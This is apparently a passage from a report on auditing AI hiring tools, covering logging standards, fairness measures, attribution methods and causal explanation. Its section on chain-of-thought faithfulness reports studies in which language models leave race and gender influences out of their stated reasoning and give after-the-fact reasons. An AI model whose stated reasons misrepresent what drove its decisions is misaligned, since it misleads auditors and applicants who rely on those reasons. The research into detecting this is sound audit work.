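ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that members voted on last winter, covers what should trigger a log entry, what to record, and who may see it. Triggers include errors, signs of drift in the model's performance, and human interventions. The provider selects which events to log according to risk, so a provider that considers wrongful rejections a minor risk could log very little about them. However, the provider's technical documentation must explain and justify its selection criteria. An auditor should ask for that justification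 before opening the log, because it is the best guide to what the log leaves out.

prEN 18229-1 makes ISO/IEC 24970 part of its own requirements, along with the standards on quality management and risk management. It also ties the storage period to the type of harm. If a harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to a cause. This could matter a great deal for hiring. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a minimum of six months, but a pattern of bias might take two years to emerge. Auditors may well disagree about whether losing a job opportunity is irreversible.

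Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had reached public enquiry. In July, Portail Qualité still listed both, and the transparency draft, as under development. DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* (2026) refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", so ISO and IEC may have published the international text since. A catalogue entry for the European draft gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties apply to hiring tools. That draft also relies on the unfinished risk management standard. ETUC expected the international text to support Article 12 "at least in part", if the Commission assesses it favourably.

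### One decision in the log

The table below shows a possible log record for one application to the employer, which interviews people who score at least 60. For each field, the last column gives a question the auditor could not answer without it.

| Field | Entry | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028; opened 10:42:07, decided 10:42:51 | Did the recruiter have enough time to read the application? |
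| Model version | 3.2.1 | Did this recommendation come from the version that the testers examined? |
| Input reference | Application 48213, with stored copies of the CV and of the data the model received | Did the tool read the application correctly? |
| Score | 57 | How close was the applicant to an interview? |
| Recommendation | Reject | Did the recruiter follow the tool or override it? |
| Reviewer | Recruiter 07 | Was this person trained, and do they catch fewer errors than their colleagues? |
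| Action | Confirmed | What happened to the applicant? |
| Reason | "Only two years' experience" | What did the recruiter think justified the decision? |

The recruiter in this record repeated a mistake made by the tool, which had misread a date. The auditor can find the mistake by following the input reference, which shows that the CV lists ten years' experience while the data that reached the model lists two. Without the input reference, the decision would look sensible, because the recruiter spent 44 seconds on the application and gave a relevant reason that would look like evidence of careful review.

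The log should include the recommendation because an auditor can't always infer it from the score. If the employer raised the cut-off from 55 to 60 in February and kept no record of the date, an auditor can't tell from a score of 57 alone which recommendation the recruiter saw. The log should therefore record changes to the employer's settings as well as to the model.

The model version determines how far the auditor can rely on earlier tests. prEN 18229-1 treats the version as central to traceability, which it defines for Article 12 as being able to reconstruct from the logs whether the system was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market. If the logs don't record the version and the provider released version 3.2.1 on 10 March, the auditor can separate the new version's errors from the old one's only by date, which is unreliable because the employer may have installed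 the new version later.

Even a complete set of such records doesn't show which recommendations were wrong, so it can't supply a catch rate by itself.

### What logs miss

Some applications never reach the log. If the employer's website received 10,300 applications in March and the tool logged 10,000, then 300 people may have received no score, perhaps because the tool couldn't open their files. An auditor can find this gap by comparing the two totals, but only if someone counted the applications independently of the tool. The ISO/IEC draft says that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and prEN 18229-1 has a clause on continually reassessing what to log.

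Other evidence disappears within seconds. If the tool used a language model to summarise CVs, the auditor would want the exact text the model received, including the provider's hidden instructions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that this text is usually lost with the request unless the software saves it. They add that the longest-lasting evidence, such as weights and training data, is often the most useful for finding a cause, but it usually stays with the provider, where the people who first notice the harm can't get it.

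A version number may also be wrong, because the provider could change the model, or a filter around it, without updating the number. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed output and the exact version and settings that produced it. The AI Act does not define such a mechanism. Meanwhile, an auditor can submit the same 200 applications every week. If their scores change by more than the tool's normal random variation while the version number stays the same, something in the system has changed. This test takes little effort but can miss changes. If an update affects a random 1% of applications, there is about a 13% chance that none of the 200 scores will change.

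Recruiters may write their reasons after the fact. A recruiter who confirms 60 rejections in the morning and types 60 reasons after lunch is probably justifying the decisions rather than recording why they made them. The log should timestamp each reason separately and keep the earlier wording when someone edits it. Identical phrases across dozens of applications are another warning sign. Even a prompt and honest reason doesn't establish what caused the decision.

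Components from other companies create another gap. The hiring tool might send each CV to an outside company's program, which extracts the dates. The provider's log would contain the CV it sent and the dates it got back, but not which version of the program extracted them. The provider's contract can require the supplier to return a version number with every result and to keep old versions available for retesting. An auditor who finds no such clause should report the misread date as a fault that nobody can trace.

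### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Detailed logs contain personal data about applicants and recruiters. The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to identify and meet privacy and security requirements for their logs. According to VDE's summary, the draft allows third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and deletion, so an auditor should prepare to meet these conditions before requesting the logs.

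Auditors seldom need names, so the employer can replace them with codes. Removing gender and nationality too would protect applicants better, but it would prevent the auditor from comparing how the tool treats different groups. As a compromise, a separate organisation could hold those details, match them to the codes, and give the auditor only totals for each group.

Access to the model carries security risks, since a leaked copy could help competitors or let applicants work out how to cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers companies that develop the most capable AI models, suggests that auditors work at the company's premises or on secured devices that the company monitors. It also recommends test environments in which the company can't observe or influence the tests, so that it can't prepare for them. These two safeguards conflict, because a provider that monitors the auditor's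 laptop can learn which applications the auditor is testing. Technical protections that keep the model secret from the auditor and the tests secret from the company may eventually solve this. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in public use.

Trade secrets are a harder problem because, as Verma and colleagues warn, companies sometimes cite them to obscure their processes on purpose and keep outside auditors away. Ways to protect real secrets during an audit include confidentiality agreements and "clean rooms", an arrangement from company mergers in which selected people examine sensitive documents in isolation. The auditor of the hiring tool could inspect the scoring formula this way and publish the error rates without revealing the formula.

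If a company still refuses without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor draw an adverse inference, meaning that the refusal counts against the company. That seems right when the auditor asked for something ordinary, such as last month's override log. For more unusual requests, it is safer to report that the company refused access and that the auditor could not verify the requirement. The requirement should not count as met in either case.

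### What auditors get in practice

The 2025 review by Verma and colleagues sorts the obstacles to auditing AI into four groups. The technical obstacles are complex, opaque models and huge datasets. The organisational ones include poor documentation and logging, partly because developers who move quickly between projects see documentation as slow and optional. The third group is a lack of adequate tools, shared measures and training for auditors. In one interview study cited in the review, 35 auditors described many available tools, but the researchers concluded that these did not adequately support accountability. The regulatory obstacles include abstract legal principles, few requirements to admit outside auditors, and little protection for auditors against lawsuits.

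The review draws these groups from earlier literature and does not measure how often each obstacle stops an audit. For the hiring tool, poor logging is probably the most urgent obstacle, because auditors can get better tools later but can't recover what a recruiter saw if nobody recorded it. In Buenos Aires, a facial recognition system that police used from 2019 lacked adequate logs and accuracy records. Only a lawsuit revealed that police had searched for nearly 15,000 people who were not fugitives and had made at least 140 wrongful stops or arrests.

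Newer evidence comes mainly from developers of general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users. A few government institutes had tested deeper access, including to internal documents and the reasoning that models write out before answering. Companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators reassess the risks. Some companies have since agreed to deeper access, but nobody can say how often companies refuse it, because evaluators usually work under confidential contracts.

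An auditor of the hiring tool may be in a better position than evaluators of general-purpose models, who depend on the developer's goodwill. The employer can make access for auditors a condition of buying the tool, and it controls its own recruiters' records. It should settle which fields the tool will log, how long each company will keep them, and who may inspect them before it signs the contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

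## Harm as an audit target

An auditor with complete logs can find out what happened to every applicant, but can't learn from them which outcomes count as harm or how much harm is acceptable. The auditor needs to know both to reach a verdict on harm.

Three documents cover parts of this problem. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), offers guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and societies. Both the provider and the employer can use it. The draft European standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is mainly for providers. Comments on it closed in Germany on 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The third document, prEN 18283, covers bias, and its draft opened for comment in October (Napolitano, *Under the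 EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, 2026).

### From a list of harms to a verdict

The table below breaks the work into five steps and compares what each document contributes.

| Step | ISO/IEC 42005, guidance | prEN 18228, draft on risk | prEN 18283, draft on bias | What the provider still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name who could be harmed, and how | Affected parties; a taxonomy of harms and benefits | Examples of hazards and the harms they lead to | Groups at risk, starting from an EU list | How far to look beyond the examples |
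| Choose a measure | Scales for rating impacts | Probability and severity of harm | A metric for each risk, with a justification | The metric |
| Set an acceptable level | Thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses | Objective criteria, but no levels | Tolerances, fixed before testing | The number |
| Test | – | A test plan, monitoring and reports | Tests of data and outputs; tests of real outcomes only recommended | Whether to follow applicants to the final decision |
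| Decide about the harm that remains | Approval, monitoring and review | Evaluation of each remaining risk and of the total | A "bias profile" in the technical documentation | Whether to sell the tool |

The provider first decides which groups of people to consider. prEN 18283 starts from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose list includes sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. Career gaps are not on it, so a provider that used only this list would not test directly for the hiring tool's best-known fault. A test by sex or disability might still reveal the fault, because people often have gaps after caring for children or being ill. The auditor should ask which groups the provider considered and left out.

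According to its published abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, the bias standard covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their specification. The abstract uses the word "includes", so the standard may cover other bias too. But a provider could argue that because its specification never mentioned career gaps, the tool is meant to mark them down.

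prEN 18228 requires providers to set an acceptable level of risk, so an auditor can easily fault a provider that set none, but it is much harder to fault one that set a lenient level. prEN 18283 requires providers to fix tolerances before the test, which at least stops them from measuring 19% and then announcing a limit of 20%. The auditor should check that the limit is dated before the results.

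Napolitano also reports that, under the bias draft, providers must show through testing that a system is acceptable rather than presume it. This matters most for small groups. Suppose the provider's limit is that the tool may reject no more than 10% of qualified applicants with a disability, and the tool rejects one of the 20 such applicants in the test. The observed rate is 5%, but a tool with a true rejection rate of 20% would reject at most one of the 20 about 7% of the time, so the test hasn't shown that the tool is within the limit, and the provider needs more test cases.

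Testing a hiring tool's outputs but not the hiring outcomes leaves a large gap, because the tool only makes recommendations, and recruiters can correct its bias or add their own. A provider could meet every requirement in the draft based on the tool's recommendations alone, without ever learning which applicants its customers rejected.

At the last step, prEN 18228 has a clause on the hierarchy of risk controls. In product safety, such a hierarchy normally puts removing a hazard ahead of warning people about it. The provider should therefore try to stop the model from marking applicants down for career gaps before relying on a warning to recruiters. The draft also treats the total remaining risk separately from each individual risk, which is sensible because several small unfair effects may all fall on the same applicants.

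### Why a company and an applicant rank defects differently

Suppose the hiring tool has two defects. It crashes for an hour most weeks, which costs the provider €3,000 a month in refunds but harms no applicant, because applications wait in the queue. It also rejects qualified people from one ethnic group far too often. The rejected applicants don't know this, so the provider estimates a 2% chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost it €200,000. The expected yearly loss is €36,000 from the crashes and €4,000 from the unfair rejections, so the provider fixes the crashes first. Anyone who ranked the defects by harm to people would put the rejections first and hardly worry about the crashes.

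The provider's ranking of defects depends on how likely the provider is to lose money, while the other ranking depends on how likely an applicant is to lose a fair chance at a job. Larger fines would bring the two rankings closer together, but only for defects that somebody is likely to detect.

The JRC researchers found that many standards start from the organisation's own aims. prEN 18228 does not, and its scope excludes risks to organisations. It counts damage to property or the environment only where this can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

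EU discrimination law doesn't let an employer simply offset the harm to a few dozen applicants who lose an interview against faster answers for 9,000, even if the total benefit is larger. If a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, the employer has to show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. The risk draft has an annex on such questions. DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) lists the annex's headings, which include who is legally bound to respect a right and how to judge the extent of an interference. The annex is only informative, so an auditor can use it to challenge the provider's criteria but not to fail the provider.

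### One set of results, several verdicts

Suppose the provider has named the people at risk and must now choose a measure of bias. An auditor compares two groups of applicants for one kind of job. "Selected" means the tool recommended an interview, and a panel of experts has judged which applicants were qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 500 |
| Selected | 400 (20%) | 85 (17%) |
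| Qualified applicants | 400 | 150 |
| Qualified but rejected | 80 (20%) | 75 (50%) |
| Unqualified but selected | 80 of 1,600 (5%) | 10 of 350 (2.9%) |
| Qualified among those selected | 320 of 400 (80%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |

The ratio of the selection rates is 17% divided by 20%, or 0.85. New York City's law on hiring audits uses the same kind of ratio. The tool passes a common threshold of 0.8, which comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, but a qualified person in group B is two and a half times as likely to be rejected as one in group A. If the tool had rejected qualified applicants in B at the same rate as those in A, it would have rejected 30 of them instead of 75.

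The selection rates hide this because group B has a larger share of qualified applicants, 30% against 20%. A tool that recognised qualified applicants equally well in both groups would select a larger share of group B than of group A.

The pass is also less statistically certain than the failure. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.69 to 1.05, and the tool would have failed if it had selected six fewer people from group B. The gap between the two groups' rejection rates for qualified applicants is 30 percentage points, with an interval from about 21 to 39, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it.

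Suppose the provider repairs the tool so that it selects 80% of qualified and 5% of unqualified applicants in both groups. It now selects 27.5% of group B and still selects 20% of group A. The ratio of A's rate to B's is 0.73, so the repaired tool fails the 0.8 test that the faulty one passed. Even a tool that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would fail, with a ratio of 0.67.

Napolitano explains that a tool cannot satisfy all the usual definitions of fairness when the groups have different underlying rates, and that the draft of prEN 18283 acknowledges this. The formula for how reliable a selection is shows one of the conflicts. Write *q* for the share of a group that is qualified, *t* for the share of its qualified applicants whom the tool selects, and *u* for the share of its unqualified applicants whom it selects. The share of selected people who are qualified is then

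*q × t / (q × t + (1 − q) × u).*

When *t* is 80% and *u* is 5% in both groups, the result is 80% for group A and 87% for group B, only because *q* differs. The tool's recommendations are therefore less reliable for group A, even though its error rates are the same in both groups.

### The case for each measure

Comparing selection rates, known as demographic parity, does not require anyone to decide who was qualified, so an auditor can calculate the ratio from the log every month. It is also the safest measure when judgements of who is qualified are prejudiced. If the panel undervalued people in group B, the other measures would carry its prejudice into the audit. But the provider can improve the ratio without helping anyone the tool wrongly rejected. If the tool selected 15 more unqualified people from group B, the ratio would be a perfect 1.0 and the same 75 qualified people would still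 be rejected.

Equal opportunity, which compares the share of qualified people selected from each group, comes closest to measuring the harm that applicants care about. But an employer never sees rejected applicants at work, so the measure depends on a panel's judgements of who was qualified, which people can dispute.

Predictive equality compares, across groups, the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects. This matters most where being selected is the harm. If a tool selects people for a fraud investigation, its mistakes harm innocent people, and those people should not come mostly from one group. In hiring, a mistaken interview does the applicant little harm, but unqualified members of group A got interviews nearly twice as often as those of group B, and applicants competing with them could reasonably object.

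The fourth measure, predictive parity, compares the share of selected people in each group who are qualified. It suits a recruiter who wants a recommendation to mean the same thing for everyone, and the employer can check it on people it has interviewed. On its own it would be misleading here, because group B's 88% is probably a sign that the tool demanded more of them before selecting them, even though the figure looks favorable to them.

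For this tool, the rejection rate among qualified applicants seems the best main measure, with selection rates as an easily calculated monthly warning. The bias draft lets the provider decide, so the provider could choose the ratio of selection rates, justify it by its simplicity and long use, set the tolerance at 0.8 and pass. An auditor can partly address this by calculating all four measures and reporting them next to the provider's justification.

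The published alternative, a European document on treating unwanted bias in classification models, doesn't remove the problem. It is based on an ISO text, but *Standardised bias?* notes that it is a technical specification, not a standard.

### Who should choose?

Choosing between these measures means deciding what employers owe to applicants. Galvagna (2023) argues in *Inclusive AI governance* that technical committees seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to make such decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published the discussion paper while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act.

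EU legislators are supposed to leave only technical choices to the standards bodies. The law on watercraft, for example, sets maximum noise levels in decibels, so a committee only has to work out how to measure and achieve them. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so whoever turns that into a number makes a political choice. Galvagna adds that most members of the drafting groups work for companies. Civil society organisations struggle with the time the work takes, its opaque procedures and the dominance of industry.

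Galvagna thinks more funding for these organisations would help, but probably wouldn't supply the missing legal and political guidance. The paper therefore also suggests that the Commission write its own "common specifications", or that a benchmarking institute answer the questions the committee avoids. Its evidence comes from a small number of interviews, partly because committee members' names are generally not public, and Galvagna doesn't present it as conclusive.

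The European Commission defended the process in February 2026, after the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about it to the European Ombudsman. The Commission argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical and industry expertise, and that companies need legal certainty about their duties. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the membership list doesn't show who employs each expert. The Commission also pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft, and that the European Parliament and member states can object to a harmonised standard after its publication in the Official Journal.

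The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case record for the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which asks for more openness in how the standards bodies do this work.

The need for usable criteria is a good reason to have a standard. Without one, the hiring tool's provider will choose the measure alone, and it has a more direct interest in the result than a committee that includes consumer groups and trade unions. This shows that someone has to choose the measure, but not that it should be the committee. The Commission could choose it instead. In February it had no plans to, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

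Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. The committee would find it hard to do both for hiring tools. It would arguably be interpreting what non-discrimination means if it required equal opportunity as the fairness measure, but if it names no measure, providers can choose one that their tools pass.

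A committee is well suited to deciding how to calculate each measure, how many applicants a test needs and which figures a provider must report. Legislators, courts or equality authorities could then decide how large a gap is tolerable in hiring. For this to work, people outside the company have to see the figures. Napolitano objects that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile, so applicants can't learn which idea of fairness the provider chose or challenge it. An employer could fix this for its own applicants through a contract that requires the provider to let it publish the profile.

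### Harms that a test of one system misses

Some harms grow when many employers buy the same tool. Suppose qualified applicants from group B each apply to five employers. If each employer uses a different tool that wrongly rejects half of them, and the tools' mistakes are independent, about 3% will be rejected everywhere. If all five use the same tool with the same settings, and it gives an application the same score each time, 50% will be rejected everywhere. An audit at any one employer would find the same 50% error rate in both situations. Only someone who looks across employers can see that the shared tool shuts people out of a whole line of work. The provider knows who its customers are, so an auditor should ask it how many of those hiring in the same region and occupation use the same model.

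Other harms affect a group without any decision that an individual could point to. Napolitano describes an investigation by the campaign organisation Global Witness into job adverts on Facebook. In France, Facebook showed adverts for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and adverts for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found in 2025 that this was discriminatory. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision and argued that its system aims to reach the people most interested in an advert.

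A woman who never saw the advert for a mechanic's job has no rejection to appeal and does not appear in any employer's log. If the employer's advertising did not reach women like her, an auditor of the hiring tool could find perfectly equal treatment among the 10,000 applicants and still miss most of the people who lost out. To find that harm, the auditor would need to include the advertising in the audit.

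Harms can also occur before anyone uses the tool. In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) sort harms by whether they affect individuals, groups or society, and by whether they arise from extracting resources, processing them or deploying the system. They find that audits and similar checks mostly deal with harm to individuals at deployment. At the extraction stage, the Democratic Republic of Congo accounts for more than 70% of the world's cobalt mining, and by one estimate more than 40,000 of the workers are children. At the processing stage, companies outsource the labelling of training data to low-income countries, notably Kenya, sometimes under exploitative conditions. Training models also uses energy, and the total effect on the environment can be large even if each model's share is small.

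One objection is that these harms are a matter for supply-chain audits in general, since laptops and search engines depend on the same mines and power stations. Thomas and colleagues accept that the harms overlap but reply that AI adds to them, for instance by increasing demand for personal data and creative work. They want AI auditors to borrow from the certification schemes and reporting rules that other industries use, although they consider most of these approaches immature or poorly applied in AI.

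The European draft prEN 18228 deals with risks associated with the use of AI systems, which probably leaves out harm to a miner or a data labeller. ISO/IEC 42005 is broad enough to let an organisation consider such people, but as guidance it can't require this. Repeating the tests of the hiring tool wouldn't reveal these harms, because the evidence is in the provider's purchasing records. An employer that cares about them could write a separate criterion into the contract, such as a duty to record which companies labelled the training data and what they paid their workers. The auditor would then report on the provider's purchasing separately from the tool, since a tool can treat every applicant fairly and still depend on badly paid labour.

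## Causal explanation as an audit target

Suppose an auditor finds that the hiring tool rejects half of the qualified applicants in one group. The employer and the applicants will want to know why. That question can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Which inputs did the tool's output depend on? The auditor has to run the model on altered applications or examine its internals.
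- What change would have altered the decision? This takes the model, the employer's cut-off, and a rule about which changes count.
- What caused a harm in the world, such as a qualified person losing an interview? The auditor needs evidence about recruiters and applicants as well as the model, ideally from an experiment.

The answers can differ for the same person. The model may have marked an applicant down for a career gap, while the recruiter would have rejected them anyway for lacking a licence.

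### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for a score. Many attribution tools use a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players. Write *N* for the set of *n* inputs, and *v(S)* for the score when the inputs in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have those of a reference applicant. The share of input *i* is

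*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],*

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In effect, the formula switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far the score moves when *i* changes.

For example, an applicant might score 57 against a cut-off of 60 in a model that uses only experience and career gaps. The reference applicant, with ten years' experience and no gap, scores 70. Changing only the experience to the applicant's two years gives 64, changing only the gap gives 68, and changing both gives 57. Experience lowers the score by 6 points if it changes first and by 11 if it changes second, so its share is the average, −8.5. The gap lowers the score by 2 points if it changes first and by 7 if it changes second, so its share is −4.5. The two shares add up to the 13-point difference between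 the two applicants.

If we instead compare the same applicant with somebody who also has two years' experience but no gap, and who scores 64, experience gets a share of zero and the gap gets −7. The main reason is now the gap, although the model and the applicant have not changed. An auditor therefore needs to know the reference applicant as well as the shares. A provider that wanted to hide the effect of career gaps could choose a reference applicant with the same gap.

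Attribution can also vary from run to run. Twenty inputs form more than a million subsets, so software usually works from a random sample of them, and two runs may rank the inputs differently. The auditor should repeat the calculation and report how much the results vary.

### The change that would have altered the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have produced a different recommendation. With *f* and *c* again standing for the tool's score and the cut-off, and *d(x, x′)* for the size of a change, the tester looks for the *x′* that makes

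*d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) ≥ c.*

For the applicant who scored 57, removing the employment gap would raise the score to 64, and having ten years' experience would raise it to 68; either change is enough. Which change is smaller depends on how the tester weighs a year of experience against a month of unemployment, so two honest testers can give different answers. An employer could tell the applicant only about the experience, and its explanation would still be true.

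This kind of explanation helps someone contest a decision. If the tool misread ten years of experience on an applicant's CV as two, the applicant knows what to complain about. But the explanation describes only how the model responds to an altered form, so an applicant who returns with eight more years of experience may still be refused an interview.

### What caused the rejection

To answer the third question, researchers use a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An intervention sets one variable from outside the model, removes the arrows that lead into it, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The notation *P(Y | do(X = x))* means the probability of *Y* after such an intervention. It can differ from *P(Y | X = x)*, the probability of *Y* among cases where *X* happened to be *x*.

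Suppose recruiters reject 90% of the applicants whom the tool recommends rejecting. This doesn't show that the tool influenced them, because a weak application makes both the recommendation and the recruiter's rejection more likely. To test for influence, the employer could hide the recommendation for a random half of these applicants. If recruiters reject 70% of that half, the recommendation raises the rejection rate by 20 percentage points.

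Even this experiment can't establish whether the recommendation caused a particular applicant's rejection. Of every 100 such applicants, recruiters reject 90 when they see the recommendation, and between 20 and 30 of those would have got an interview without it. The number exceeds 20 if some recruiters react against the recommendation and interview people they would otherwise have rejected. For a rejected applicant picked at random, the chance that the recommendation made the difference is therefore between 22% and 33%. An auditor can use logs to reconstruct what a recruiter saw and did, but not what the recruiter would have done without the recommendation.

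### Two models with the same outputs

Suppose an employer's 1,000 past applicants come from one town. The only local firm that offers relevant experience is in the north of town and hires people who live nearby. All 600 applicants with at least five years' experience live in the north, and the other 400 live in the south. Model A recommends an interview for anyone with at least five years' experience, and Model B recommends one for anyone with a northern postcode.

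| Experience | Postcode | Applicants in the audit data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years or more | North | 600 | Interview | Interview |
| Five years or more | South | 0 | Interview | Reject |
| Under five years | North | 0 | Reject | Interview |
| Under five years | South | 400 | Reject | Reject |

The models agree on every applicant in the data, so they have the same accuracy and result on any measure of unequal outcomes. A larger sample from the same town wouldn't distinguish them if it had the same pattern.

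To tell the models apart, the auditor has to change one input while holding the other fixed. For example, model A offers an interview to an applicant with eight years' experience and a southern postcode, while model B rejects the same applicant. One invented application like this is enough if the auditor is allowed to submit it. An auditor who has only the logs must wait until someone with that combination applies.

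Attribution can fail here too. If an interview counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the average is 0.6 and a northern applicant is 0.4 above it. One version of the Shapley calculation fills in missing inputs from people who resemble the applicant. A northern postcode then implies long experience, and long experience implies a northern postcode, so each input gets 0.2 under both models. Another version fills in missing inputs independently. It correctly gives the whole 0.4 to experience for model A and to postcode for model B, but it has to run the models on combinations of inputs that nobody in the data has.

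Real applications are harder to alter cleanly because a school or a former employer's address can reveal where someone lives even after the auditor changes the postcode. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed names from résumés, added membership of a college's alumni network, and found that language models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges. They acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige or region.

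Invented applications also can't show which model is better at choosing staff. The employer would need to know how experienced people from the south perform in the job. It has never employed one, so it would have to hire some or find records from another town. Although Model A's decisions don't depend on postcodes, living in the south may well make people less likely to get an interview, because southerners have fewer chances to gain experience. An auditor would need facts about the town to find out.

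### Whether language models state their real reasons

If the hiring tool used a large language model, it could write out its reasoning before each recommendation. An auditor may be tempted to use this text, called a chain of thought, as evidence because it looks like a recruiter's notes. A chain of thought is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). It can be unfaithful by giving reasons that did not affect the recommendation or by leaving out reasons that did.

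*Position* (2026) describes how an auditor can test for false reasons by altering the factors presented as decisive and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the stated reasoning implies. If the stated reason for a rejection is that the applicant has only two years' experience, and the tool still rejects the application when this is changed to ten, experience was not decisive.

Omitted reasons are harder to find, because the auditor has to guess what they are. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the guessing. A language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might matter, and software then produced two versions of each application that differed in one factor. The researchers reported a factor if it shifted the audited model's decisions by more than chance would explain and that model cited it in at most 30% of the cases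 where the decision flipped.

Researchers tested seven models on 1,336 hiring cases, as well as on loan and university admissions cases. Factors the models did not mention shifted interview rates by about three to five percentage points. The gender and race effects in hiring favoured women and Black applicants, so an auditor who tested only for the opposite bias would have missed them. One model also favoured Spanish speakers, which may be reasonable for some jobs. About a third of the biases found across the three tasks had confidence intervals that included zero, so an auditor should repeat the test before relying on a small effect.

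Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but adding a real company's name, location and culture brought the bias back, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. The researchers searched the stated reasoning for mentions of race or gender and found none, even for the 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. Zero mentions in 63 cases is strong evidence that the model rarely reports such an influence in this task, since a true rate above 5% would probably have produced at least one.

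Disclosure rates are higher in some other tests. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints inserted. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Earlier work that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend on the classifier used, and three classifiers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Auditors comparing two models should therefore use the same classifier for both.

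Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. A log that keeps only the final answer may therefore omit most of the useful acknowledgments.

The difference between the hiring and multiple-choice results may come partly from the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. A model that adds up the months in ten previous jobs probably needs its written steps. But it can reject a CV without writing any steps and produce a plausible reason afterwards, as Karvonen and Marks also suggest. The auditor should therefore trust the written calculation more than the stated reason for rejection, but test both.

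### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations. They can add a kind of causal evidence by changing something inside the model while keeping the application the same.

Karvonen and Marks did this with race and gender. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for, say, male and female applicants, and took the difference as a direction *u*, rescaled to length one. They then moved every activation *v* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction:

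*v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u.*

The product *⟨v, u⟩* measures how far *v* lies along *u*, so the edit removes that difference and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In four open models, the edit cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below one. It also reduced the bias linked to colleges, although the researchers had found the directions using explicit demographic signals. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

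The edit is useful to an auditor even if the provider never installs it. If neutralising gender inside the model closes the gap between men and women, the model was very probably using gender or something closely tied to it, though nothing in its stated reasoning indicated this.

The method needs access to the model's internals, and it can run into the same problem as the two hiring models. If every northern applicant in the data is experienced, the difference between northern and southern activations will reflect experience as well as postcode. Karvonen and Marks avoided this by taking their directions from a separate, artificial set of examples. An auditor would need a similar set for postcodes, and would have to guess that postcodes mattered before building it.

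### What standards and law ask

NIST published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, make those reasons meaningful to their audience, and operate only within the limits of its knowledge. Under the remaining principle, explanation accuracy, an explanation should correctly reflect why or how the system produced its output. This is close to faithfulness, but the principles were voluntary and set no pass mark.

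ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes explanation methods and offers guidance on choosing them. It defines two kinds of reason that an explanation can express: a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, and a justification, which is enough to support the decision but involves no assumption about what affected it. If a rejected job applicant is told "only two years' experience", the reason could be either, so an auditor should ask the provider which it means. The specification also allows explanations for end users to put comprehension ahead of faithfulness. This is sensible for the applicant, but it makes such an explanation weak evidence of what caused the decision.

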